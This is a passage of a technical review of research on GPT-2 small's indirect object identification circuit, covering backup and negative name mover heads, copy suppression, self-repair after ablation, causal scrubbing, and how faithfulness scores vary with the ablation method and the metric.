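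The backups behave differently from one another in the intact model, which makes their role harder to explain. Head 11.2, for example, normally favours "John", so it can't help after the knockout simply by doing more of what it did before. The team did not investigate these differences thoroughly.

A lower threshold would have included more heads, and one could repeat the procedure by removing the eight backups and looking for whatever compensates for them. Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The arbitrary cut-off is therefore less damaging, but the circuit's scores are also little help in deciding which heads belong in the class.

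The team hypothesized that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero, which favors models that keep working when parts of them fail. *The Hydra Effect* later found compensation in a language model that Google DeepMind had trained without any form of dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small.

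### Copy suppression

Knocking out the name movers also changed the negative name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the logit difference less, and 10.7 began to raise it. The 2022 guess that these heads "hedge" the model's predictions doesn't explain this change.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a more specific account of head 10.7:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
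2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. It lowers the token's logit.

For instance, earlier components predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and suppresses the repetition, which makes "war" more likely. On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. Removing the name movers removes their prediction, so the head has much less to suppress.

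Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. To study what the head attends to, McDougall and colleagues gave it a query that represents the prediction of a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the token that best matched the query was the predicted token itself.

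They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains on ordinary web text. They removed everything from the head's output except its suppression of tokens that it attends to, and kept this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $D_{CS}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression remains and $D_{MA}$ is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is mean-ablated, the share explained is

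$$1 - \frac{D_{CS}}{D_{MA}} = 76.9\%$$

This is a strong result for a single head, especially because it covers general text and not just IOI. But it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a token.

The guess that 10.7 hedges the model's predictions also has some support. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, so the head makes predictions more cautious. McDougall and colleagues point out that this may be a side effect, and that such heads may instead form to correct naive copying by earlier parts of the model.

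To confirm the link with IOI, they replaced the name movers' input to the two negative heads with its ABC counterpart. The heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. So the negative heads pick out "Mary" because the name movers have already done so.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. When the name movers copy a name, their output reduces the backup heads' attention to that name. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to and copy the name more. This mechanism is less well understood. McDougall and colleagues expected the backup heads to respond to the name movers' prediction, the part of their output that directly raises Mary's logit. Removing that part from the signal to the backup heads made little difference to most of them, so these heads must respond to something else in the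 name movers' output, which the paper does not identify.

### A worked example of compensation

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

DE is a component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. If nothing downstream responds to an ablation, the logit changes by exactly the direct effect, and self-repair is zero.

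The same calculation works for a logit difference. The numbers below are invented, but they roughly match the proportions found in GPT-2 small.

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.8 | 0.0 | −3.8 |
| Negative name movers | −1.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Backup name movers | 0.3 | 2.5 | +2.2 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
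| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

The name movers' direct effect falls by 3.8, but the total falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−3.8) = 3.6. The negative heads account for 1.4 of this, or 39%, because they still push against "Mary" but less strongly.

In the real model, McDougall and colleagues also attribute 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. (Their text describes ablating all three name movers, but the chart's caption mentions only those in layer 9.) Most of the rest comes from heads that had little effect before the ablation. Heads can therefore contribute a lot in the intact model even if ablating them causes only a small drop, and the drop alone doesn't show whether other heads compensated by doing the same work or merely stopped opposing it.

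The negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a token, the model predicts it less strongly, which leaves less for 11.10 to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore increases the suppression from 11.10, so single knockouts understate the effects of these heads as well.

### Self-repair outside IOI

*The Hydra Effect* looked for compensation beyond a narrow task in a small model. It tested a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The team measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the model's preferred answer and by how much that answer's logit fell after resample ablation of the layer, using activations from 15 other prompts.

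For most prompts and layers, ablation gave a smaller figure than the direct effect. One would expect a larger one, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. In the paper's main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs normally pushed against the preferred answer, and they pushed less after the ablation, much as the negative name movers do. The 2022 knockouts let all the MLPs change in response, so some of the compensation on IOI may come from components that the circuit doesn't describe.

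Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda studied single heads. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data and resample-ablated one head at a time. They also tested other models, including GPT-2 small. In each model, they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring noise on tokens where the head did nothing. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average.

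Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the original direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had a considerable direct effect, but this did not clearly correlate with the damage done by ablating it. Adding a fixed correction to a head's knockout score therefore could not recover its "true" importance.

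Some of the repair requires no later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains gets amplified. If the ablated head affects nothing but the final stream, the change in the correct token's logit is

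$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair in general. It probably matters less for the IOI score, because it multiplies the logits of both names. The same 2% change would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. Still, because of this rescaling, even knocking out a head in the last layer can understate its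 contribution.

### Whether anything is being repaired

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already depend on earlier ones in the intact model, and that an ablation only changes the input to that fixed relationship. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that a component switches on when another one fails.

They test this by changing a component gradually. For IOI, they paired prompts from the same template with the two names exchanged, and adjusted the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when these heads have their normal outputs and −1 when they have their outputs from the partner prompt. At 0 they are halfway between, with no preference for either name. The claim is that the contribution $E_r$ of a later head $r$ follows a straight line within this range:

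$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the name movers. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a head a counterweight.

The intervention could affect ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, so reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raised its contribution by about 0.89. Head 11.2 had the next steepest, at −0.127.

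Head 11.10 had a curved response at first. When the team controlled the output of 10.7 along with the name movers, the curve became nearly straight and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. This fits the earlier finding that the two negative heads compensate for each other.

Name mover 10.0 is also among the seven. It contributes to the answer in the intact model, and more when 9.6 and 9.9 weaken, so it is both a primary and a backup head.

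The evidence is weaker for the backup heads. The new paper identifies 11.6, one of the seven counterweights, as a backup head, but it is not on the 2022 list. Of the eight original backups, four follow the law, 10.1 and 10.6 show no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the altered name movers because they are in the same layer. Among the four backups that most resembled name movers in 2022, only 10.10 follows the law, with a slope of just −0.018. Leaving 10.0 free may have reduced the need for backups. The result also depends on the choice of reference run, since all ten reachable heads had reliable slopes under another convention.

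A straight line also doesn't settle whether a head is a backup. For example, a head with $\text{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.1$ contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.1 when the name movers' signal is gone, as one would expect from a backup. The experiment is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the heads that responded, but it doesn't show that all of them were doing something useful beforehand.

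Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern on a true-or-false task in four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Of 81 later components, such as individual MLP neurons, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well, but a curve through the same three points did better, so the relationship is smooth but not exactly linear. Layer norm explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below the 30% suggested for ordinary ablations. Much of this gap may arise because replacing an activation with its value from a matched prompt does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

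If this view is right, a complete circuit should record how strongly each later head depends on the name movers, and grouping some heads into a separate standby class is a poor substitute. This view also affects how to interpret knockouts, because an ablation value chosen without reference to the prompt removes a different amount of signal from each prompt. Mean ablation gave head 9.9 a dose close to neutral on average, and the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for only 8% of prompt pairs, compared with 40% for head 9.6. These means were not the ABC averages of 2022, which may give different doses, but any fixed replacement value could have the same problem.

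### Predicting joint knockouts

One practical test of importance scores is whether they predict the effect of removing several heads at once. In the worked example, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.2, and removing only the negative heads would raise it by 1.9 if no other heads responded. Adding these effects predicts that removing both groups raises it by 1.7. But without the name movers, the negative heads subtract only 0.5, so the actual increase is 0.3.

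Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, ran this kind of test on the 13 name movers, backups and negative heads. He measured the average effects of mean-ablating 160 combinations of these heads, fitted several models to the results, and used them to predict the effects of 320 new combinations of four to ten heads. A model that added up a fixed effect for each ablated head had a mean error of 0.486 in logit difference. Counting the heads removed from each class and including interactions between the classes reduced the error by 19%, to 0.395.

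Adding one interaction, between the number of name movers removed and the number of negative heads removed, was enough to achieve nearly all of the improvement. A model with only this interaction had an error of 0.394. The interaction is expected from copy suppression, though Erramilli cautions that the result does not single out one pair of classes as the explanation. The remaining error is considerable compared with a normal logit difference of about 3.5, so class membership alone gives only a rough prediction.

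He then used the predictions to choose a single ablation, the same for every prompt, that would lower the logit difference by a set amount, such as one logit. The better predictions did not reliably improve the results, because they only covered the average effect across prompts. An ablation that lowers the logit difference by one on every prompt has the same average effect as one that lowers it by zero on half the prompts and by two on the rest, but only the first meets the target.

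In a follow-up on 512 new prompts with a target change of one logit, ablations chosen by their predicted average effect missed the target by 1.09 logits on average, while ablating nothing would have missed by exactly 1. Using a model trained to predict the miss directly reduced the average miss to 0.89. Even an accurate average knockout effect can therefore poorly predict what the heads do on a particular prompt, and the 5% drop that led to the discovery of the backup heads is such an average.

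## Causal scrubbing and the missing paths

The tests described so far switch off whole heads, so they can only show whether the circuit contains the right heads. The published diagram also has arrows between heads, which represent claims about the routes information takes. A circuit could include every head that matters and still leave out most of the routes.

Redwood Research developed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, partly in response to the IOI work. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 paper, then ran it on the IOI circuit with 100 prompts. The circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference in one version of the test and 22% in another, compared with 87% in the paper. He reported this in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment was not peer reviewed and only outlines the set-up.

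### Nodes, edges and paths

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A path is a chain of edges from the input to the output. Because all components share the residual stream, a path can go through one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, has $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, even ignoring token positions.

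The 2022 definition of a circuit includes edges, but the faithfulness test checks only nodes, and the heads it keeps can interact in any way the model allows.

The induction heads show why the faithfulness test is lenient. In the diagram, their signal at S2 reaches the name movers only through the S-inhibition heads, which change the name movers' queries. But a name mover at END also computes a key and a value from the residual stream at S2, which contains the induction heads' output. If that key marks "John" as a repeat, the name mover could attend less to "John" without the S-inhibition heads. The diagram omits this path, but the faithfulness test leaves it open because the induction heads and name movers both belong to the circuit.

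Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route in the diagram contributes 2 to the logit difference and the shortcut contributes 1. A node test keeps both and scores the circuit at 100%, while a test that feeds the shortcut information from an unrelated prompt scores it at 67%.

Testing edges would rule out this shortcut, but an edge test still computes a single output for each head and sends it along all of that head's remaining edges. Suppose heads A and B both feed head C, which feeds D and E, and the hypothesis contains only the paths A→C→D and B→C→E. Keeping the four edges also allows A→C→E. A path test computes C's output twice, once for D with the correct information from A and once for E with the correct information from B.

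*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contains an edge-level version of the IOI circuit. This version splits each head into queries, keys and values, includes MLPs, and connects every member of one group to every member of the next wherever the diagram has an arrow between them. It has 1,041 edges and a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11 on the same prompts and not far below the 87% from the node test.

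### How causal scrubbing works

A mistake in an early version of the IOI work shows why Redwood wanted a more systematic test. The team had used averages over ordinary IOI prompts instead of ABC prompts, so knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do little harm. Switching to ABC prompts fixed this, but researchers still had to design each ablation by hand and work out what it left intact.

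Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, derive the ablations from the hypothesis instead. They credit the IOI work as a strong inspiration. Any claim about how a model works implies that certain changes to its activations should not affect its behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at the same time:

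1. **State the hypothesis as a graph.** Researchers draw a graph of the computation that they think the model performs, and match each of its nodes to a part of the model. They thereby declare all other parts unimportant.
2. **Unfold the model into separate paths.** Each path from input to output gets its own copy of the prompt. Two paths can then receive different prompts even if they pass through the same head.
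3. **Resample the unimportant inputs.** Starting at the output and working backwards, the algorithm replaces every input declared unimportant with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt.
4. **Resample the important inputs, within limits.** These also get values from other prompts, but only from prompts that agree on the feature that the node supposedly represents.
5. **Compare performance.** The researchers average the scrubbed model's performance over many samples and compare it with that of the original model.

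Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C doesn't matter. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm may take A's activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. It may not take B's activation from that run, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. It may take D's, because the combined answer is "yes" for both inputs, and it may take C's from a run on any input. If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should change the model's performance much.

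Causal scrubbing goes further than an ordinary circuit test, which does not intervene inside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those within the circuit.

Making all the changes together can give a very different result from making them one at a time. In *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research also tested the standard account of induction heads, using a model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. According to this account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come from a previous token head. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the induction heads' contribution to performance, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow through additional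 paths raised this to 86%.

The 2022 path patching experiments also tested connections a few at a time. They could show that each connection in the circuit diagram mattered, but not that these connections were enough when all the others were cut.

### Variengien's two runs

Variengien used a simplified version of the method. He gave the paths in the circuit the correct prompt and gave all other paths a prompt from the same template with a different subject and indirect object. This version skips step 4, so his runs test whether the paths in the circuit are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what the heads represent, for instance whether the S-inhibition heads carry a position signal. Miller and colleagues describe the first kind of question, whether a given path matters for the task, as the now standard problem of circuit discovery.

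He tested two hypotheses about which paths matter. One allowed MLPs everywhere along the circuit's paths, since the 2022 paper had treated MLPs as black boxes. The other allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, but allowed more information to enter the circuit.

| | MLPs allowed | Direct connections only |
|---|---|---|
| Between heads in the circuit | Direct, or through any MLPs | Direct |
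| Keys and values of the name movers | As in the diagram, with any MLPs | From the first MLP at IO and S1, and everything that feeds it |
| Queries of the S-inhibition heads at END | Embeddings and MLPs | All heads and MLPs |
| Queries of the duplicate token and induction heads at S2 | Embeddings and MLPs | All heads and MLPs |
| Keys and values of the duplicate token heads at S1 and IO | Embeddings and MLPs | All heads and MLPs |
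| Values of the previous token heads at S1 and IO | Embeddings and MLPs | All heads and MLPs |
| Logit difference | 1.854 | 0.831 |
| Share of the original | 50% | 22% |

These logit differences correspond to odds of about 6 to 1 and 2 to 1 for Mary over John, far below the full model's 35 to 1.

The second hypothesis allows more paths into the circuit than the first, and these extra paths carry correct information, so they should help if they have any effect. The fall from 50% to 22% therefore probably comes from cutting out the MLPs between the circuit's heads. The arrows in the diagram seem to stand for much unexplained MLP computation, which agrees with the 2022 joint MLP knockout result.

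The choice of replacement prompts may have made the test easier to pass. Unlike ABC prompts, Variengien's replacements still contain a repeated name. If they also kept the order of the names, the scrubbed paths still carried the correct position signal, the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads write. Leaving a path that carries only this signal out of the circuit would then not have lowered the circuit's score, and ABC replacements might have produced lower scores.

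### The spread of the results

Variengien gives the scores as 50% ± 57 when MLPs are allowed and 22% ± 64 when they are not. The ± figures are standard deviations, which describe how much the score varies from prompt to prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{100}$, or only about 6 percentage points. The average is therefore probably between 39% and 61% in the first case and between 9% and 35% in the second, so random variation cannot account for the gap to 87%.

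The comment gives a standard deviation of 2.127 logits for both runs, which must be a mistake in one of them. A score of 1.854 at 50% implies an original logit difference of about 3.7, and 2.127 is 57% of that. For the run with direct connections only, 64% of 3.7 would be about 2.4. Perhaps he copied the figure from the other run, but the averages do not depend on it.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their spread implies that the scrubbed model prefers John on about a fifth of prompts when MLPs are allowed and on more than a third when they are not. The full model does so on less than 1% of prompts. So the circuit works on some prompts and fails on others, rather than reproducing a weaker version of the model's preference on every prompt.

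Some of this variation presumably comes from the random replacements. Variengien did not know its main source, but suspected that different names activate different structures inside GPT-2 small. He noted that the full model's logit difference also varies, with a standard deviation of around 30% of the mean.

### What the scores say about the circuit

Variengien suggests two reasons why his scores are so far below the paper's 87%. The first is that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. The second is that causal scrubbing keeps only selected paths, while the faithfulness test keeps whole nodes. In his example, the name movers can receive the induction heads' output under the faithfulness test but not under causal scrubbing.

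Only the second reason would mean that the diagram is missing routes. Neither run changed one factor without the other, so the runs do not show how much each factor contributed. The edge-level circuit's score of 79% suggests that a test can cut many connections without such a large loss. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different prompts and the edge-level test allows some combinations of edges that a path test would rule out.

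His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small achieves its high logit difference, but that "many more paths" also matter, and the team had no concise way to describe them. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, but not enough to make him strongly question the paper's claims.

Causal scrubbing gives no reason to doubt that the name movers copy names or that the S-inhibition heads direct their attention. But Wang and colleagues' claim that their 26 heads complete "the bulk of this task" is harder to defend at the level of paths, because the heads perform half of it with unexplained help from the MLPs and less than a quarter through direct connections.

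Lawrence Chan, who helped develop causal scrubbing, drew a harsher conclusion in a review on LessWrong. He wrote that Variengien's results suggest the circuit is "importantly incomplete" and reveal a limitation of experiments that intervene only on nodes. He added that the team could not have known this at the time, because causal scrubbing did not exist yet and the team's own results had inspired it. Chan had himself helped the team respond to its peer reviewers.

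The two conclusions are compatible. A short list of paths can be the best one available and still omit most of what produces the behaviour, if many other paths each contribute a little. The 2022 team had encountered this problem when they tried to explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and found many components with small effects.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the IOI paper and the work on causal scrubbing, later called the IOI results "mediocre" in a review of Redwood Research's method. In his account, the method's negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability work a few months later. He came to think that researchers will not find very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples. That claim is much broader than the IOI result can support, but the poor score of the standard account of induction heads also influenced his view.

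### Criticism of the method

The method's developers later admitted that the scores are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that his biggest regret was believing he knew what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. He considered explanations that scored 20% or 50% "partially correct", but could not say whether that was good enough to be useful.

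Part of the difficulty lies in the baseline. For experiments that measure loss, where lower is better, Chan and colleagues calculate the share recovered as

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the model's outputs. This is a very low bar for a confident model, because shuffling makes it confidently wrong. On a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, Redwood's most detailed explanation recovered 72% by this measure, with a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always assigned a 26% probability to "balanced", the true frequency in the dataset, would have had a loss of only 0.573.

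The IOI figures don't have this problem, because they are fractions of the logit difference, where zero means no preference between the two names. Still, nobody has established what score a correct explanation of a real language model should achieve. One commenter on the original post worried that the method is too strict a test of whether something is a circuit.

The method can also accept a false hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. This can happen when errors cancel out. For example, a model receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. To test the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit. The model is still wrong half the time on average, so the hypothesis passes. Looking at individual inputs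 would expose the problem, because the swaps make the model worse on some and better on others.

This weakness makes a high score less convincing but doesn't help explain a low one. If some of the scrubbing errors on IOI prompts cancelled out, the averages of 50% and 22% understate how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's.

A hypothesis can also score well because it rules out few paths. If it treats every path as important, nothing is resampled and the score is perfect. Researchers therefore have to weigh the score against how specific the hypothesis is. By this standard, the run with only direct connections did poorly, since every head and MLP could contribute to most of the circuit's inputs and it still kept only 22%.

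Results also depend on how researchers draw the model's graph. They may rewrite it in any form that computes the same outputs. For example, they can split one head's output into two parts and declare one of them unimportant. Chan and colleagues regard this freedom as one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

Finally, causal scrubbing can be slow because the algorithm may visit the same component once for every important path through it. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Shlegeris nevertheless doubted that a simpler method would be enough. He saw the main contribution as a single score for an entire explanation, and he did not know how to get one without making all the interventions at once.

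### Later tests of the connections

Variengien's runs indicate that a lot is missing, but they don't identify the missing paths. Later work has examined particular connections.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checked three connections for which the 2022 paper specifies whether information enters through queries, keys or values. Two of these run from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries and from the previous token heads to the induction heads' keys. For each receiving head, the 2026 paper ranked earlier components by their contribution to the relevant input on 100 IOI prompts, then repeated the analysis on matched ABC prompts.

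Components that the 2022 team found by path patching appeared among the contributors much less often on the ABC prompts, while the change for other components was far smaller. The connections in the diagram therefore seem to be specific to the task and not just permanent features of the model. This is good evidence for the arrows in the diagram, but the comparison was not designed to measure how much of the behaviour they account for together.

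*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also traced signals between heads on IOI prompts, but only where a head attends mainly to one token. Its estimate of how much one head changes another's attention leaves out any processing between the two. If the MLPs between heads contribute as much to the behaviour as Variengien's runs suggest, this method would miss an important part of the paths.

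*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports specific missing edges for a variant of the task in which the indirect object's name also occurs twice. Restoring ten edges from the name's second occurrence to the duplicate token and previous token heads brings the circuit's normalised faithfulness to 0.77.

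## How the faithfulness score depends on ablation and metric

The tests so far have given the IOI circuit scores from 22% to 87%, but they differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Miller and colleagues varied the details of the 2022 faithfulness test. Seemingly minor changes altered the score substantially, in one case raising the median well above 100%.

### Six choices behind one percentage

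Miller and colleagues describe any test of this kind with six choices. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured faithfulness.

| Choice | Options | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Ablation value | Zero, noise, a mean or a resampled activation | Mean over ABC prompts |
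| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage a normal run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The 87% therefore covers the heads in the circuit but not the connections in its diagram.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when all are called faithfulness.

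The two directions and two sets give four tests. In a normal run, researchers can damage everything outside the circuit, which should leave the correct answer intact, or damage the circuit, which should make the model lose that answer. In a run on an altered prompt, they can restore the circuit's normal activations, which should bring the correct answer back, or restore everything else, which should not.

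Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit's normal outputs in another run both test whether the circuit is enough, but the restoring test is easier to pass. A name mover head's output in the normal run already reflects everything that influenced it there, including heads outside the circuit, so inserting that output into another run could recover much of the answer even if the account of the earlier heads were wrong.

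### What each change did to the score

In their IOI experiments, Miller and colleagues always ablated everything outside the circuit in a normal run, as the 2022 team had done. The other details made a large difference:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of using their mean | Lower |
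| Ablate at all token positions instead of distinguishing the circuit's own | Lower |
| Use more ABC prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The difference between resampling and means was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.

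Resampling and small ABC samples may both lower the score by leaving traces of particular names that can disrupt later heads. Resampling uses a single prompt, so the traces stay at full strength. The 2022 team averaged about seven ABC prompts per template, which reduces the traces to $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38%, of that strength if the prompts vary independently. A larger sample comes closer to the true mean of the ABC distribution, which the 2022 test was meant to use, so that test probably understated the circuit's score.

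The edge result matters most because an edge test at the circuit's own token positions comes closest to testing the 2022 hypothesis. Its median is well over 100%, so the circuit's output usually leans more strongly toward "Mary" than the full model's does. Cutting connections can have this effect if some of them normally push the output away from "Mary". Copy suppression is a plausible example. The 2022 account has no connection from the name movers to the negative name movers, so an edge test would cut that connection, and the negative heads would then suppress "Mary" less. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

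The edge-level circuit in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* scored only 79%. Miller and colleagues classify that paper's method as resampling at all token positions. Both choices lower the score, which may explain the apparent conflict with this result.

Even with a fixed method, the score varies widely from prompt to prompt. When Miller and colleagues ablated nodes with means, as in 2022, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

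Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the method, though not always in the same direction. One completes variable names in the descriptions of Python functions, in a model with four attention layers. Restricting this circuit to its stated token positions lowered its score, whereas the same restriction improved the IOI circuit's score. No general correction can therefore convert a score from one method to another.

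The second circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left it with about 33% accuracy, the rate for random guessing. Resampling lowered accuracy to 0%, because the replacement prompts always named an athlete from a different sport. Resampling therefore removed the right answer and also supplied a wrong one, so a low score under it doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is missing something. ABC prompts are less misleading because they contain no obvious answer.

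### What the averages hide

The 2022 team averaged the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the model, and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues also computed the ratio for each prompt and averaged afterwards:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{circuit}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{model}]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{circuit}}{\text{model}}\right]$$

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so the first formula gives 100%. The individual ratios are 75% and 200%, so the second formula, which averages them, gives 137.5%.

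The 2022 choice seems better here, because the second formula gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model assigns the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%, which is probably how the extreme outliers arise. GPT-2 small assigns the wrong name a higher logit on 0.7% of IOI prompts, so in a large sample some of its logit differences will be close to zero.

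However, a ratio of averages allows errors in opposite directions to cancel out. If the model's logit difference is 4 on both prompts and the circuit's is 8 and 0, the circuit scores 100% while being wrong by 4 each time. Taking the absolute difference on each prompt before averaging would reveal this. For the model M and the circuit C,

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \le \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,|f(M(X);X) - f(C(X);X)|\,\big]$$

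In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. The published gap of 0.46 is therefore a lower bound on the circuit's average error per prompt.

A reviewer raised this point when the team submitted the paper to ICLR. Lawrence Chan later agreed that the circuit does not hold up well under the mean absolute difference and is probably overfit to the metric.

He still considers the plain mean the right metric, for a reason Redwood Research gives in its appendix on causal scrubbing. If noise drives part of a model's behaviour, an explanation that matches every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a network with random, untrained weights would then need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting.

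This is a good reason to ignore variation without a pattern, but some of the variation on IOI is systematic. The circuit scores consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, and a full account of the mechanism should explain why. Researchers could report a separate mean for each order, which would show such differences without requiring anyone to explain noise. Chan also limits his argument, noting that explaining a model's average success is not enough if the purpose is to understand how it fails. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

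The logit difference has another limitation, which no change in the averaging would fix. It compares two names and ignores every other word. In this invented example, the circuit gives both names a tenth of the probability that the model gives them:

| Prompt | Model: Mary, John | Circuit: Mary, John | Odds for Mary over John |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50%, 2% | 5%, 0.2% | 25 to 1 in both |
| Second | 40%, 1% | 4%, 0.1% | 40 to 1 in both |

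The circuit scores 100% on each prompt, yet it gives more than 90% of the probability to words other than the two names.

The same ICLR reviewer objected to the original definition of the task on these grounds. According to Chan, the draft described IOI as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments showed only that the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The authors clarified this late in the review. The programme chairs also asked them to discuss the limitations more critically and to justify or tone down their claims.

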